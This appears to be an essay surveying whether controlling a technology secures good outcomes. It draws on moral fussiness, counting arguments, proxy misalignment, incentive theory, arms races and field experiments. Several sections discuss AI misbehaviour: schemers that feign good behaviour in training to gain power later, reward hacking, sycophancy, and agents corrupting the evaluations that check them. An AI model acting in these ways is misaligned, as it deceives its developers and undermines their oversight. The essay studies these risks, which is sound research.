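Forethought defends multiplication with examples from individual lives. Someone with good health, close friends and plenty of money who also suffers from severe depression is one problem away from an excellent life, but their wellbeing may be closer to the average than to the best. This is a convincing example of one bad factor spoiling the rest, but other goods can compensate for each other. A town with a dull museum and wonderful parks is still a good place to live. The value of a future probably depends on both kinds of factor, in proportions nobody knows.

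The model also assumes that nobody influences the factors. If people could keep each one in the top half of its range, with chance settling where in that half it fell, a little over 40 per cent of futures would reach 0.24, compared with 1.5 per cent when nobody intervenes. People wouldn't need to get any factor exactly right, but they would need to know what all five were.

### Fussy and easygoing views

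Forethought calls a moral view "fussy" if few futures come close to the best by its standards, and "easygoing" if many do. Forethought sets the value of human extinction with no worthwhile successor at 0, and the value of the best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 1. A near-best future is worth at least 0.9 and a mostly great one at least 0.5. A view is fussy if, by its standards, a mostly great future is very unlikely, say below 1 per cent, when people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes.

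The numbers in between come from comparing a future with a gamble. A future is worth more than 0.5 only if having it for certain beats a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. If this future falls short of mostly great, a 60 per cent chance of eutopia with a 40 per cent chance of extinction is better, though most people would think it mad to take that bet.

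One reason to be fussy is scale. Forethought estimates that people could affect at most 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. A civilisation that filled all the galaxies would still fall far short unless it chose something close to the best use of its resources, because some uses are probably far better than almost all the others.

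Views on which value levels off sound more relaxed, but Forethought argues that most of them aren't:

- If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity can only move the total slightly. Over such a short stretch the curve is almost a straight line, so in practice value still grows in proportion to resources.
- If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, and good and bad things count separately, small amounts of bad become decisive. Suppose one utopian star system is enough to get halfway to the upper limit, and bad things count symmetrically. One terrible star system among 10²² good ones is then enough to keep the future from being mostly great.
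- If good and bad things cancel out before the limit applies, the view really is easygoing. But it has the odd result that a million galaxies of horrors, exactly balanced by good things elsewhere, would become mostly great with the addition of a single happy star system.

Forethought concludes that the correct moral view is probably fussy. Even if it is, a moral theory's idea of the best differs from what people want. A person can want a good dinner without wanting the best possible dinner. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that many of the futures they rate low would be wonderful in absolute terms. In a later essay, they add that some people may think things are about as good as they can get if their friends and family live well and nothing terrible happens elsewhere. For such people, the set of wanted outcomes is large. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think most people probably have no consistent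 ranking of all possible futures.

Fussy views still matter, because an outcome can satisfy everyone who has a say and be terrible for others. Most people since the beginning of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or savage punishments, and many saw nothing wrong with these practices. Future people might own digital minds the way people own software today. If those minds are conscious, owning them could be a mistake that a survey of human satisfaction would not detect. Giving such minds full voting rights could also go badly on some views, because they could multiply quickly and outvote humans on everything.

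People's standards also rise. People who have clean water, plentiful food and modern medicine still find plenty to complain about, though someone from the year 1500 might think those three things were paradise. The wanted set may therefore be smaller for people who live in a common-sense utopia than for people who only imagine it. It is still far larger than the near-best set, and arguments that the near-best set is tiny don't show that people would be unhappy with nearly everything else.

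### Why rare outcomes can be likely

A counting argument has the form "few of the possible cases are good, so a good case is unlikely". This is sound when every case has the same chance, as in a lottery, but it fails when something makes the good cases more likely. A technician who gets each of the ten switches right 95 per cent of the time will set all ten correctly 60 per cent of the time, and at least eight of them 99 per cent of the time. A printer who reproduces a novel of 500,000 letters hits a target of more than two million bits without relying on luck.

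Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, opens with a similar warning. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers aim for those shapes. Wings evolved more than once because natural selection favoured them, even though very few genomes code for working ones.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope (2024) dispute a counting argument about scheming that Carlsmith set out in an earlier report. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training so it can gain power and pursue other aims later. The argument is that an AI that behaves well for honest reasons needs fairly specific goals, whereas a schemer could have almost any goal. On this view, there are more possible schemers, so we should expect training to produce one unless something prevents it.

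Belrose and Pope reply with a parody of the counting argument. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers by showing it 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of rules that fit those 992 examples has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these rules give wrong answers to most other problems. Networks trained this way do well on sums they have never seen, although by the counting argument this one should have memorised its examples and learned nothing about addition. Larger networks usually do better, even though they can represent more wrong rules.

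Networks can represent the bad rules. Tom Goldstein and colleagues, whose work Belrose and Pope describe, succeeded in training networks to fit their examples and fail on everything else. These networks often had internal settings close to those of networks that worked. Ordinary training still finds a good solution instead of one of these bad ones.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that people should treat all possibilities as equally likely when they have no reason to favour any. The rule works for the faces of a die only because manufacturers make dice fair. If you applied it to every angle at which a die could come to rest, you would expect dice to balance on a corner fairly often. Belrose and Pope estimate a chance of perhaps 0.1 per cent or less that scheming would arise spontaneously in future AI systems.

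The parody is a good objection to a plain count, but it doesn't support a figure that low. If we can't infer what training will produce from the number of possible schemers, then schemers could be rare or common. Belrose and Pope briefly give further reasons, including that scheming requires chains of if-then reasoning that would be hard to do inside a network. That reason was stronger before AI models began to work through problems in long written steps.

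In a comment on their essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the count should be weighted, because simple rules correspond to many more settings of a network than complicated ones. A weighted count correctly predicts that the network will learn to add. It doesn't give the same reassurance about an AI's goals, because a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goals were, so the training examples can't distinguish one goal from another. Byrnes accepts that this applies only to an AI already good at deception and long-term planning.

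Others point out that overfitting, which means memorising examples and failing on new cases, used to be a serious problem, and that researchers worked hard on methods to avoid it. Their success doesn't show that people were wrong to worry, and nobody has yet solved scheming in the same way.

The agent that learned to run to a coin's usual place instead of to the coin is evidence for both sides. It learned the wrong goal, but another commenter under the essay notes that the researchers fixed this by moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of the training rounds. Countless strange rules would also have fitted the new examples, yet the agent learned the one the researchers wanted. However, they had to know what had gone wrong to fix it, which is easy with a coin but might not be with an AI that hides its aims.

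Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI* (2026), compares these arguments to a creationist one. Creationists calculate that the odds of a working protein assembling by chance are something like one in 10⁷⁷, and conclude that evolution is impossible. They ignore that selection keeps small improvements, and that things that work tend to resemble other things that work. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96 per cent alike, so one can evolve from the other fairly easily. Gyges argues that AI developers similarly train a system on human writing and build it by modifying earlier systems that they can study, rather than picking at random from all possible minds. The result therefore depends on which minds developers can reach from where they are, and whether they know enough to choose a good path.

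This is a strong reply to anyone who infers near-certain disaster from the size of a space of possibilities, as Gyges thinks Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares do. It is a weaker reply to the worry that training selects for the wrong thing. Natural selection favors traits that help organisms reproduce, and it produced tapeworms as well as wings. A selection process reliably finds things that meet its criterion, which helps people only if that criterion closely matches what they want. Gyges accepts that careless developers could cause a disaster and that human writing contains values that are bad for humans.

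In the discussion under *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, one commenter argues that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any space of goals, unless somebody builds very specific information into how that share is measured. The essay's author replies with an example from biology. Most strings of DNA that would produce a creature at least as clever as a mouse would produce a blob of brain without legs, yet nearly all the clever animals people know of have legs, because legs are useful. Nobody yet knows whether training can favour "doesn't kill people" as easily as evolution favoured legs.

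The same commenter offers some made-up odds to illustrate his reasoning. A superintelligent network with random settings might have one chance in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ of being friendly. Training on human text might raise that to around 20 per cent, and further training to around 50 per cent. Although he is defending counting arguments, the count barely affects his final figure. He could have started from one in a million and still reached 50 per cent, so the useful disagreement is about what the training does.

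### Ways to hit a small target

People might reach a good future without anybody aiming for one. Few people in history have tried to make the whole world richer, but it has become far richer because individuals pursued their own gain and found that trade helped. Forethought expects that in a world of material abundance and very capable AI, people would probably get much more of what they want for themselves than they do today. This is the prediction that matters to anyone who only wants a good life for themselves and those close to them. Forethought doesn't expect a mostly great future to result, because self-interested people may not create lives that would be good for those living them but wouldn't benefit their creators, and they might create digital servants that are useful to them but miserable.

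People would probably have to aim for a near-best future to reach it. Reaching it would be easiest if most of those with power came to agree on what is good and acted on it. It would then hardly matter who was in control. Some readers of early drafts told Moorhouse and MacAskill that even a global dictator would, under the right conditions, work out what makes the future valuable and bring it about.

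Forethought gives several reasons to doubt this:

- People agree today about health, wealth and freedom largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people who care most about pleasure and people who care most about achievement will want different things.
- Some agreement comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when the US government was pressing it to, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.
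- People have done little moral reflection so far. Two people who set off from the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be anywhere.
- Past moral progress often came from victims who organised and protested. Chickens can't do this, and developers could design digital minds that never complain.

People may fail to agree on what to aim for whether or not there is an objective moral truth. They might learn such a truth and find it so strange that they decline to act on it. If there is no such truth, nothing guarantees that reflection will lead people to the same conclusions. Even two people who both wanted only to maximise happiness would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. This view is more pessimistic than Carlsmith's, partly because it requires agreement on such fine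 details. For people with easygoing views, broad agreement on health, wealth and freedom might be enough.

People who want different outcomes can trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, and a small minority wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they want. Sometimes one outcome can satisfy two groups. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could build a society that has both. In the model of a controller and a bystander, where control was worth *e*(1 − *q*) to the bystander, such arrangements raise *q* without anyone changing their mind.

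Trade works best between people who want different kinds of things. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, while Claudia cares about nature. Annie and Bob can each strike a better bargain with Claudia than with each other, because no act of worship would honour both gods. Similarly, two groups that each want every galaxy for their own purpose have little to offer each other. Some disagreements about AI may be hard to resolve through trade for the same reason. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes people who think a great future must be recognisably human in its values, and others who think it must be radically different, perhaps with other beings in charge. Both want to avoid a catastrophe, but they might disagree deeply about what should follow. They could still make a deal, but only if neither side insists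 on having everything.

Trade also requires having something to offer. A minority can buy what it wants if it owns a share of the resources or if others need its consent. Bystanders with neither can only hope that the people in control are generous. Forethought lists concentrated power among the main obstacles because a small ruling group is less likely to include anybody with the right moral views. Under majority rule, a majority can still ban things that it cares little about but a minority values highly.

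Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he hands over some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without her. Forethought calculates the loss if people use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out such threats. If bad things weigh as much as equally large good ones, the loss is only 2 percentage points, one for the good those resources would have done and one for the harm they do. If bad things weigh a hundred times as much, the harm outweighs all the good from the other 99 per cent, and the future is worse than extinction. Laws already forbid many kinds of extortion, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that groups with very different values could agree on rules that reliably prevent all of it.

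In an earlier book, MacAskill estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is less than 1 per cent of what it could be. The arguments about agreement and trade persuaded him to raise this to between 5 and 10 per cent. That figure is an average over many possible futures, each measured against the best feasible one, so it is compatible with a high chance that most people will get a future they would be glad to live in.

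## Models in which the controller fails to get what it wants

People who know what they want and control a technology that could deliver it may still not get it. Engineers, economists and computer scientists have modeled how this happens. People can use these models to learn which conditions lead to failure, then look for those conditions in real cases.

### What a controller needs besides control

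Chin and colleagues, whose definition of control includes reaching one's goals, count only goals that people can realistically and reliably reach and that wouldn't come about anyway. On this definition nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does, and someone who buys a lottery ticket doesn't control the draw. They list four requirements for control, and each can fail:

- The controller must be able to set goals and to change them. A tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport and refuses to try another route misses the flight and loses the holiday.
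- The controller needs a working control loop, which means sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, acting, and sensing again. On Air France Flight 447, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors for a time. The readings became unreliable, and the crew eventually lost control of the aircraft.
- The controller needs "requisite variety". The term comes from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, who argued in 1956 that a regulator must have enough different responses to counteract the disturbances it meets. A heating system that copes with an ordinary winter fails in a blizzard if it can't produce enough heat.
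- The goals of the controller's subsystems, including its staff, must be aligned with its own. The bank Wells Fargo pushed its employees to sell customers additional accounts, and employees opened numerous fake ones to raise the figure.

Having the right equipment isn't enough if nobody uses it. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so it had to call on the French and Italians when an incident happened outside those hours.

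The four requirements overlap. When the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a rubber seal had failed in the cold, which looks like a lack of variety. But NASA was also trying to reach 24 flights a year, and that goal conflicted with the goal of launching safely. The list is therefore more useful for finding possible causes of a failure than for counting failures of each kind.

This definition comes close to making "control brings success" true by wording alone, but it leaves two gaps. Chin and colleagues count people as in control of a goal if they have a system with a high chance of achieving it, even if the system fails in a particular case. They also accept that people can keep control over a goal that is no longer desirable, as when a captain steers reliably towards a port he no longer has any reason to visit. The definition therefore guarantees that controllers will usually reach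 the goals they set, but they may not be glad to have reached them.

If control means only deciding what a technology does, people can have control and still lack any of the four requirements. King Midas could reliably turn things to gold, and he would have been fine if he had also been able to change his goal before he needed to eat.

### Targets that leave something out

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. For example, a short waiting list is a fair sign of a good hospital until a ministry judges managers by it, because they then have a reason to make the list harder to join. The law is only a rule of thumb, and many targets do more good than harm.

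*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who write contracts. Both must put what they intend into terms that someone or something else will act on, and they lose part of it in the process. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when that loss is ruinous. In their model, a person cares about several goods but can change the world only through a robot. The person gives the robot a measurable stand-in for what they want, called a proxy, which covers only some of the goods. More of any good is better, but resources are limited. The robot keeps increasing the proxy as much as possible.

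Suppose four units of a resource are split equally among four goods, A, B, C and D. The proxy omits D, so the robot divides D's unit equally among the other three, which then have 4/3 each.

- If the person's total value is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, it falls from 4 to 3 × √(4/3), or about 3.46.
- If it is the product of the four amounts, it falls from 1 to 0.

The same omission causes a 13 per cent loss if the other goods can make up for the missing one, and a total loss if they can't.

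The starting point matters too. Suppose A, B and C begin with a quarter of a unit each and D has the remaining 3.25. If value is the sum of the square roots, it starts at about 3.30. As the robot moves resources away from D, value rises to 4, when all four goods are equal, and then falls to 3.46. The person ends up slightly better off than at the start, but worse off than if the robot had stopped when the goods were equal. The proxy rises the whole way, so someone watching only the proxy would miss the turning point.

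Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss is unlimited if two conditions hold:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. More exactly, for every level of value, the feasible outcomes that reach that level form a closed and bounded set.
- At least one of the goods missing from the proxy can fall low enough.

The robot then eventually drives value below any level the person names, whichever incomplete proxy it pursues and however it pursues it, as long as nobody intervenes. Conversely, if the first condition fails, a robot could pursue at least one incomplete proxy to the limit while value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

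The word "unlimited" makes the result sound worse than it is, because whether value falls without limit depends on the scale used to measure it. In the example with four goods, value can't fall below zero under either formula. If value is instead the sum of the logarithms of the four amounts, it falls without limit as D runs out, but this sum ranks the outcomes in the same order as the product does. The result is still bad, because on both scales the person ends up worse off than in any outcome where they have at least a little of everything.

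The first condition is plausible for most things people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, with some technical assumptions, it holds if each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last, relative to the resources needed to produce it. The second condition is more doubtful in practice. The theorem covers a robot that nothing else restrains, but laws, habits and other people's efforts often keep a neglected good from falling very far.

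The paper's example is a service that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. As the system optimizes the proxy, total value rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The numbers are invented, so the example shows how the mechanism works but doesn't measure how much harm real services do.

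One of the proposed remedies is to forbid the robot to change anything the proxy omits, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is safe but can be useless. In the lopsided example, it would keep 3.25 units in D while the other goods stayed scarce. It is also hard to tell a machine to leave alone many things that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to let the person change the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This isn't enough by itself, since a robot might destroy a great deal of D for a tiny gain in A before anyone could react. It works if the robot changes things slowly and doesn't waste resources. The person lists the goods they currently need most, lets the robot improve those a little, and then makes a new list.

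Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome. At each step the robot may trade only between the good the person needs most and the one they need least, and it must leave the others unchanged. If A, B, C and D start at 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 3.25, the robot first evens out A and D at 1.75 each. It then evens out B with A, and finally C with D. After three steps there is one unit of every good and the value is 4, although no proxy included more than two goods.

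This result implies that people who keep control do better than those who have it only at the start. They don't need a complete description of what they want if they can keep correcting an incomplete one. But they must notice which good has become scarce, which may be difficult if that good is hard to measure. The robot must also let them change its target.

A target can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a target that is correct except that it gives a small reward for something useful only as a means, such as money. Suppose an agent gets a true reward of 100 each time it reaches its end, but must then spend about a thousand steps in an ordinary state before it can try again. Its true reward averages at most about 0.1 per step. If the target also gives 5 for every step the agent spends holding the means, the agent scores highest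 by holding the means forever and never reaching the end.

The mistake is only 5, a twentieth of 100, but it repeats at every step, so over a long period it adds up to fifty times the best true reward. A slight error in what an AI is rewarded for can thus become the large error that value fragility requires.

### Paying for what can be measured

Economists studied the same problem in people long before language models. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill what the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Some teachers cheated. In 1989 a school in Greenville, South Carolina, caught one giving students the answers to a statewide test.

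In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a reward can do harm even when it is based on an accurate measure. For example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether he is careful. An hour of effort is equally hard for the builder whether he spends it on speed or on care, and he enjoys his work enough to put in some effort without a bonus.

Suppose a contractor is willing to work 8 hours, and the job's value is the hours he spends on care multiplied by the hours he spends on speed. With a fixed wage, he doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he follows the homeowner's wishes and spends 4 hours on each, which makes the job worth 16. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, he may work 10 hours, but he spends them all on speed, and the job is worth 0 × 10 = 0. In the model, even a tiny bonus has this effect, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed wage.

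The result is so extreme because the builder can freely shift effort between tasks and a job done without care is worthless. It also depends on the builder being willing to do decent work for a fixed wage. If the tasks help each other, as when teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, rewarding the measured task can improve both. In general, the case for rewarding one task gets weaker as other tasks competing for the same person's attention get harder to measure.

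Employers have other ways to direct effort. They can restrict what employees do on company time, or put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another. They can also give workers a stake in what is hard to measure. When Holmstrom and Milgrom were writing, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales before their own costs, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that franchisees have a reason to look after the business because they own its long-term value, while a manager with the same short-term rewards might run it down. The pattern fits their theory, but they chose the example after the fact, and other theories may fit it too.

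A controller who has only one means of control can make things worse by using it more forcefully. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls a related problem the "control paradox". As Chin and colleagues describe it, managers who want good solutions to complex problems may have to give up some control over how their staff work. Chin and colleagues see a trade-off between alignment and variety, since rules that keep staff in line also limit how they can respond to unexpected events.

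Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems. In their model, an AI agent has limited effort, and its work has more aspects of quality than its developers can evaluate. Its behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on what the developers really want, which it has absorbed to some degree. They prove that the agent will put too little effort into the aspects the developers don't evaluate. They use this to explain sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. If the people who rate answers can't always tell a pleasing error from an unwelcome truth, training rewards chatbots too much for pleasing people.

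The proof shows that some value is always lost, but the loss can be small. Suppose an agent's work has two equally valuable aspects, developers evaluate only one, and the value of each grows with the square root of the effort put into it. If the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and the developers' real aims, it puts 80 per cent of its effort into the evaluated aspect, and the work loses about 5 per cent of its value. If the evaluation gets nine tenths of the weight, the agent puts 99 per cent of its effort into that aspect, and the loss is about 23 per cent.

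Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools, such as a web browser or access to a company's files. Each tool can go wrong by itself or in combination with another. If every pair matters, 10 tools give 55 things to check and 100 tools give 5,050. Developers who can run five checks per tool would cover 91 per cent of these with 10 tools, but only 10 per cent with 100.

They conclude that gaming gets worse without limit, but lower coverage alone doesn't cause this. The table extends the square-root example, again giving the evaluation and the developers' aims equal weight. In one column, the reward for each check stays the same however many checks there are. In the other, developers keep the total reward in proportion to everything that matters and put all of it on the things they can check.

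| Tools | Share checked | Value lost, same reward per check | Value lost, all reward on the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 3.5% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

If the reward per check stays the same, the loss eventually shrinks as the evaluation covers less, because the agent diverts very little effort to the few remaining checks. The agent is then much like the builder on a fixed wage. The loss becomes severe when a large reward depends on a few measurements. How much value an AI system loses therefore depends on how developers train it as well as on how much they can check.

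Wang and Huang also conjecture, with only a partial analysis, that beyond some level of capability agents will start to damage the evaluation itself as well as exploit gaps in it. If they are right, this would undermine the most promising remedy for incomplete targets, because people can't correct a target using evidence that the agent has corrupted.

### When everyone controls their own machine

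A controller's plans can also fail because of other controllers. Chin and colleagues describe two Amazon booksellers whose price-adjusting programs together pushed the price of one book above $23 million. Neither seller could sell the book, even though each controlled its own software.

The booksellers could fix this as soon as they noticed it, but rivals can also get stuck in a situation they both fully understand. Suppose two states, A and B, are each developing an automated weapon that works exactly as ordered. Each can test it thoroughly first or rush it into service. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

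| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by testing. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state controlled its own weapon and judged its own interests correctly, but its outcome also depended on what the other state chose.

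The trap depends on the payoffs. If a state that rushed alone got only 2.5, because untested weapons often misfire, each state would prefer to test as long as it expected the other to. They could still both rush out of mistrust, but reassurance might be enough to prevent it. Finding out which game a real rivalry resembles requires evidence from outside the model.

Competition that hurts the rivals may help bystanders. Two bakeries that keep undercutting each other make less profit than if both had kept their prices high, but their customers get cheaper bread. Competition between companies is one of the main reasons people benefit from technologies they don't control. An arms race usually doesn't help bystanders this way.

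Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has applied similar reasoning to the history of technology. In a February 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he cited a well-known saying that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody to do anything, and replied that military and economic competition then forces people through it. Many groups may ignore a new technology or use it however they please until one of them uses it to gain an advantage. The others must then adopt it too or gradually lose their resources to that group.

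Dafoe proposed this account in 2015 as a mechanism for technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx, who wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. Many historians and sociologists object that determinism leaves out the people who decide which machines to build and how to use them. Dafoe thinks both sides can be right at different scales. Someone who studies one laboratory over ten years will find plenty of choices, while someone who studies many competing states over several centuries will mostly find that states fell behind when they made choices that weakened them.

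On this account, rivalry limits controllers without taking control away from them. A state can refuse a weapon, but it may not survive long if it does. Even the states that survive may not get what they want, because they might all adopt a technology that they wish nobody had invented. A historian who found that technology everywhere might wrongly conclude that people had wanted it.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil take the determinist view much further, comparing humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers only delay its arrival at the bottom. *Water Above the Ocean*, an online essay written in reply, accepts that technology has large effects. For example, societies that farmed with ploughs became more patriarchal than those that farmed with hoes, because ploughing rewards physical strength. But the essay points out that a lot of water never reaches the sea, and some of it has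 been ice for more than a million years. Similarly, the Amish still live without much modern technology, and Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult.

The Amish are weaker evidence against Dafoe's account than against the image of the stream. A powerful country defends them, so they don't have to match anybody's army. On his account, we should expect groups like theirs to survive where others shield them from competition, and the essay concedes that in feudal times stronger neighbours would have conquered less efficient societies. Competitive pressure also varies over time as the distribution of power between states changes.

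A better objection in the essay is that how an outcome comes about matters, even if the outcome is inevitable. Britain was probably always going to lose its empire, which was too large and expensive for a small country to run. But Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence came with millions of people displaced and hundreds of thousands dead. That difference was much of what people alive at the time cared about.

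Dafoe also thinks that people should keep trying to influence technology, but with an accurate picture of what is possible, so that they put their effort where it will have a lasting effect and not where competition will cancel it out. In the game between the two states, a campaign that persuaded only A to test would lower A's result from 2 to 1 and raise B's from 2 to 4. An agreement that penalized rushing by more than 1 point would make testing the better choice for each state, whatever the other did. The states would need a way to detect rushing and someone able to impose the penalty.

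## Experiments that vary who holds control

A controller can fail in all these ways and still do better than someone without control, and several experiments have tested whether that happens.

### A voucher for the wife or for the couple

*Household Bargaining and Excess Fertility* (Ashraf, Field and Lee, 2014) reports a trial with 749 married women in Lusaka, Zambia. In 2007 every household in the trial received a voucher for free contraceptives at a local clinic, with hardly any wait. The voucher covered injections, which last three to four months and leave nothing for a husband to find. The year before, the clinic had been out of injections more than half the time.

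The researchers randomly assigned the households. They gave the voucher in private to 378 women, who needed only their own signature to use it. In the other 371 households, they gave the voucher to the husband in front of his wife and required both signatures, so he could block its use.

| | Voucher given to wife alone | Voucher given to couple |
|---|---|---|
| **All women:** used the voucher | 53% | 43% |
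| **All women:** got an injection | 24% | 18% |
| **Women at odds with their husbands:** used the voucher | 63% | 47% |
| **Women at odds with their husbands:** got an injection | 28% | 15% |

The women at odds with their husbands, about a quarter of the sample, were those who didn't want a child within two years and believed their husbands wanted more children than they did. Among the other women, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Concealment explains much of the gap. In follow-up interviews, 11 per cent of the women in the private group who used the voucher admitted doing so behind their husband's back because he would have stopped them, and another 5 per cent seem to have misled him about what it was for.

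Most of the women wanted to put off having another child, and private control helped them do so for a while. From about the eighth month, fewer women in the private group gave birth, but after 14 months the pattern reversed. Ashraf and colleagues conclude that private vouchers postponed births by three to five months, a little longer than one injection lasts. They also estimate that using the clinic's services made a birth in the following year 27 per cent less likely. The paper's abstract gives this figure for the husband's involvement, which is a different comparison. I would treat the 27 per cent with caution because only about 50 women gave birth in the months it covers. Of those births, 65 per cent were to women who had said they didn't want another child for at least two years, so a voucher was evidently far from enough to give women the timing they wanted.

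The veto didn't obviously get husbands what they wanted either. In 106 couples, both partners wanted to wait at least two years before having a child, but the wife believed that her husband wanted more children eventually. Among these couples, 30 per cent of wives who had the voucher to themselves got an injection, compared with about 9 per cent of those whose husbands had a say. Some husbands may have feared that a wife who learned to get injections would keep using them when he wanted a child. Others may have preferred a birth too soon to the risk of having too few children, in which case the veto served them. Husbands also misjudged how long it takes to conceive. On average, they said they would suspect secret contraception only after 26 months without a pregnancy.

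Two years later the researchers interviewed 706 of the women again. They found no difference between the groups in separation or domestic violence. But among women at odds with their husbands, those who had received the voucher alone felt worse. Of these, 51 per cent rated their health as good or excellent compared with other women's, against 73 per cent of those whose husbands had been included. The figures for happiness and peace of mind were 54 and 69 per cent. Ashraf and colleagues suspect that husbands began to wonder why no baby had come and grew resentful. When the researchers showed the voucher to a sample of men, some said they felt "not excluded from something that belongs to me too".

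This is weaker evidence than the results on contraception. It comes from 155 women, the difference in happiness narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the sample as a whole shows no such effect. Women who received the voucher alone also gained both control and the chance to keep a secret, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. A third group, in which the wife decided and the husband knew it, would have made that possible. Ashraf and colleagues call their results on welfare inconclusive. The women with control got more of the outcome they had asked for, but some of them may have been worse off in other ways that they hadn't considered.

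### Paying for everyone to leave

A woman with a voucher could act alone, but much of what people get from social media depends on what everyone else does, even though each person decides whether to open an account. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters by comparing what more than a thousand American college students would choose for their own accounts with what they would choose if they could decide for their whole university.

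The researchers first measured how much money each student would need to quit TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. Because simply asking invites exaggeration, they offered each student a series of amounts to accept or refuse, and explained that a computer would draw the real offer. A student whose minimum was above that offer would get nothing, and one whose minimum was below it would get the full offer, so students had an incentive to answer honestly. The researchers then repeated the exercise, asking students to assume that all other participating students had also been asked to quit. Finally, they asked each student to suppose that she alone could decide whether all participating students, including her, would quit. She could demand money for making everyone quit or offer to pay for it.

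| Average for current users, over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when others have been asked to | $39 | $37 |
| What they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

So the average user would have to be paid to leave and would also pay for the app to go away. These answers are consistent if being left out is worse than taking part. Suppose a student's well-being is 0 if nobody on campus uses an app. When everyone else uses it, her well-being is −10 if she joins and −30 if she doesn't. She joins. She would need $20 to quit alone, and would pay up to $10 for everyone to quit. In general:

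payment needed to quit alone = value of using the app − value of being left out

Both values on the right are relative to a campus without the app. For TikTok, the averages give 55 = −24 − (−79), so being the only student without TikTok costs about $79 over four weeks. For Instagram, the figure is $53.

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. It is much like the prisoner's dilemma between the two armed states, and it needs no addiction or weakness of will, because each student who joins makes staying away a little worse for the rest. There would be no trap if an app only became more useful as more people joined and did not harm non-users. Nobody feels left out when a friend uses a navigation app, for instance. Students put a large positive value on the existence of maps apps, and only 5 per cent said they would rather live in a world without them.

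*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) also covers students who don't use the apps. Of these, 83 per cent would pay something to have TikTok switched off on their campus, and 56 per cent would do the same for Instagram, although the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people. Fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying, cited by 40 per cent on TikTok and 76 per cent on Instagram.

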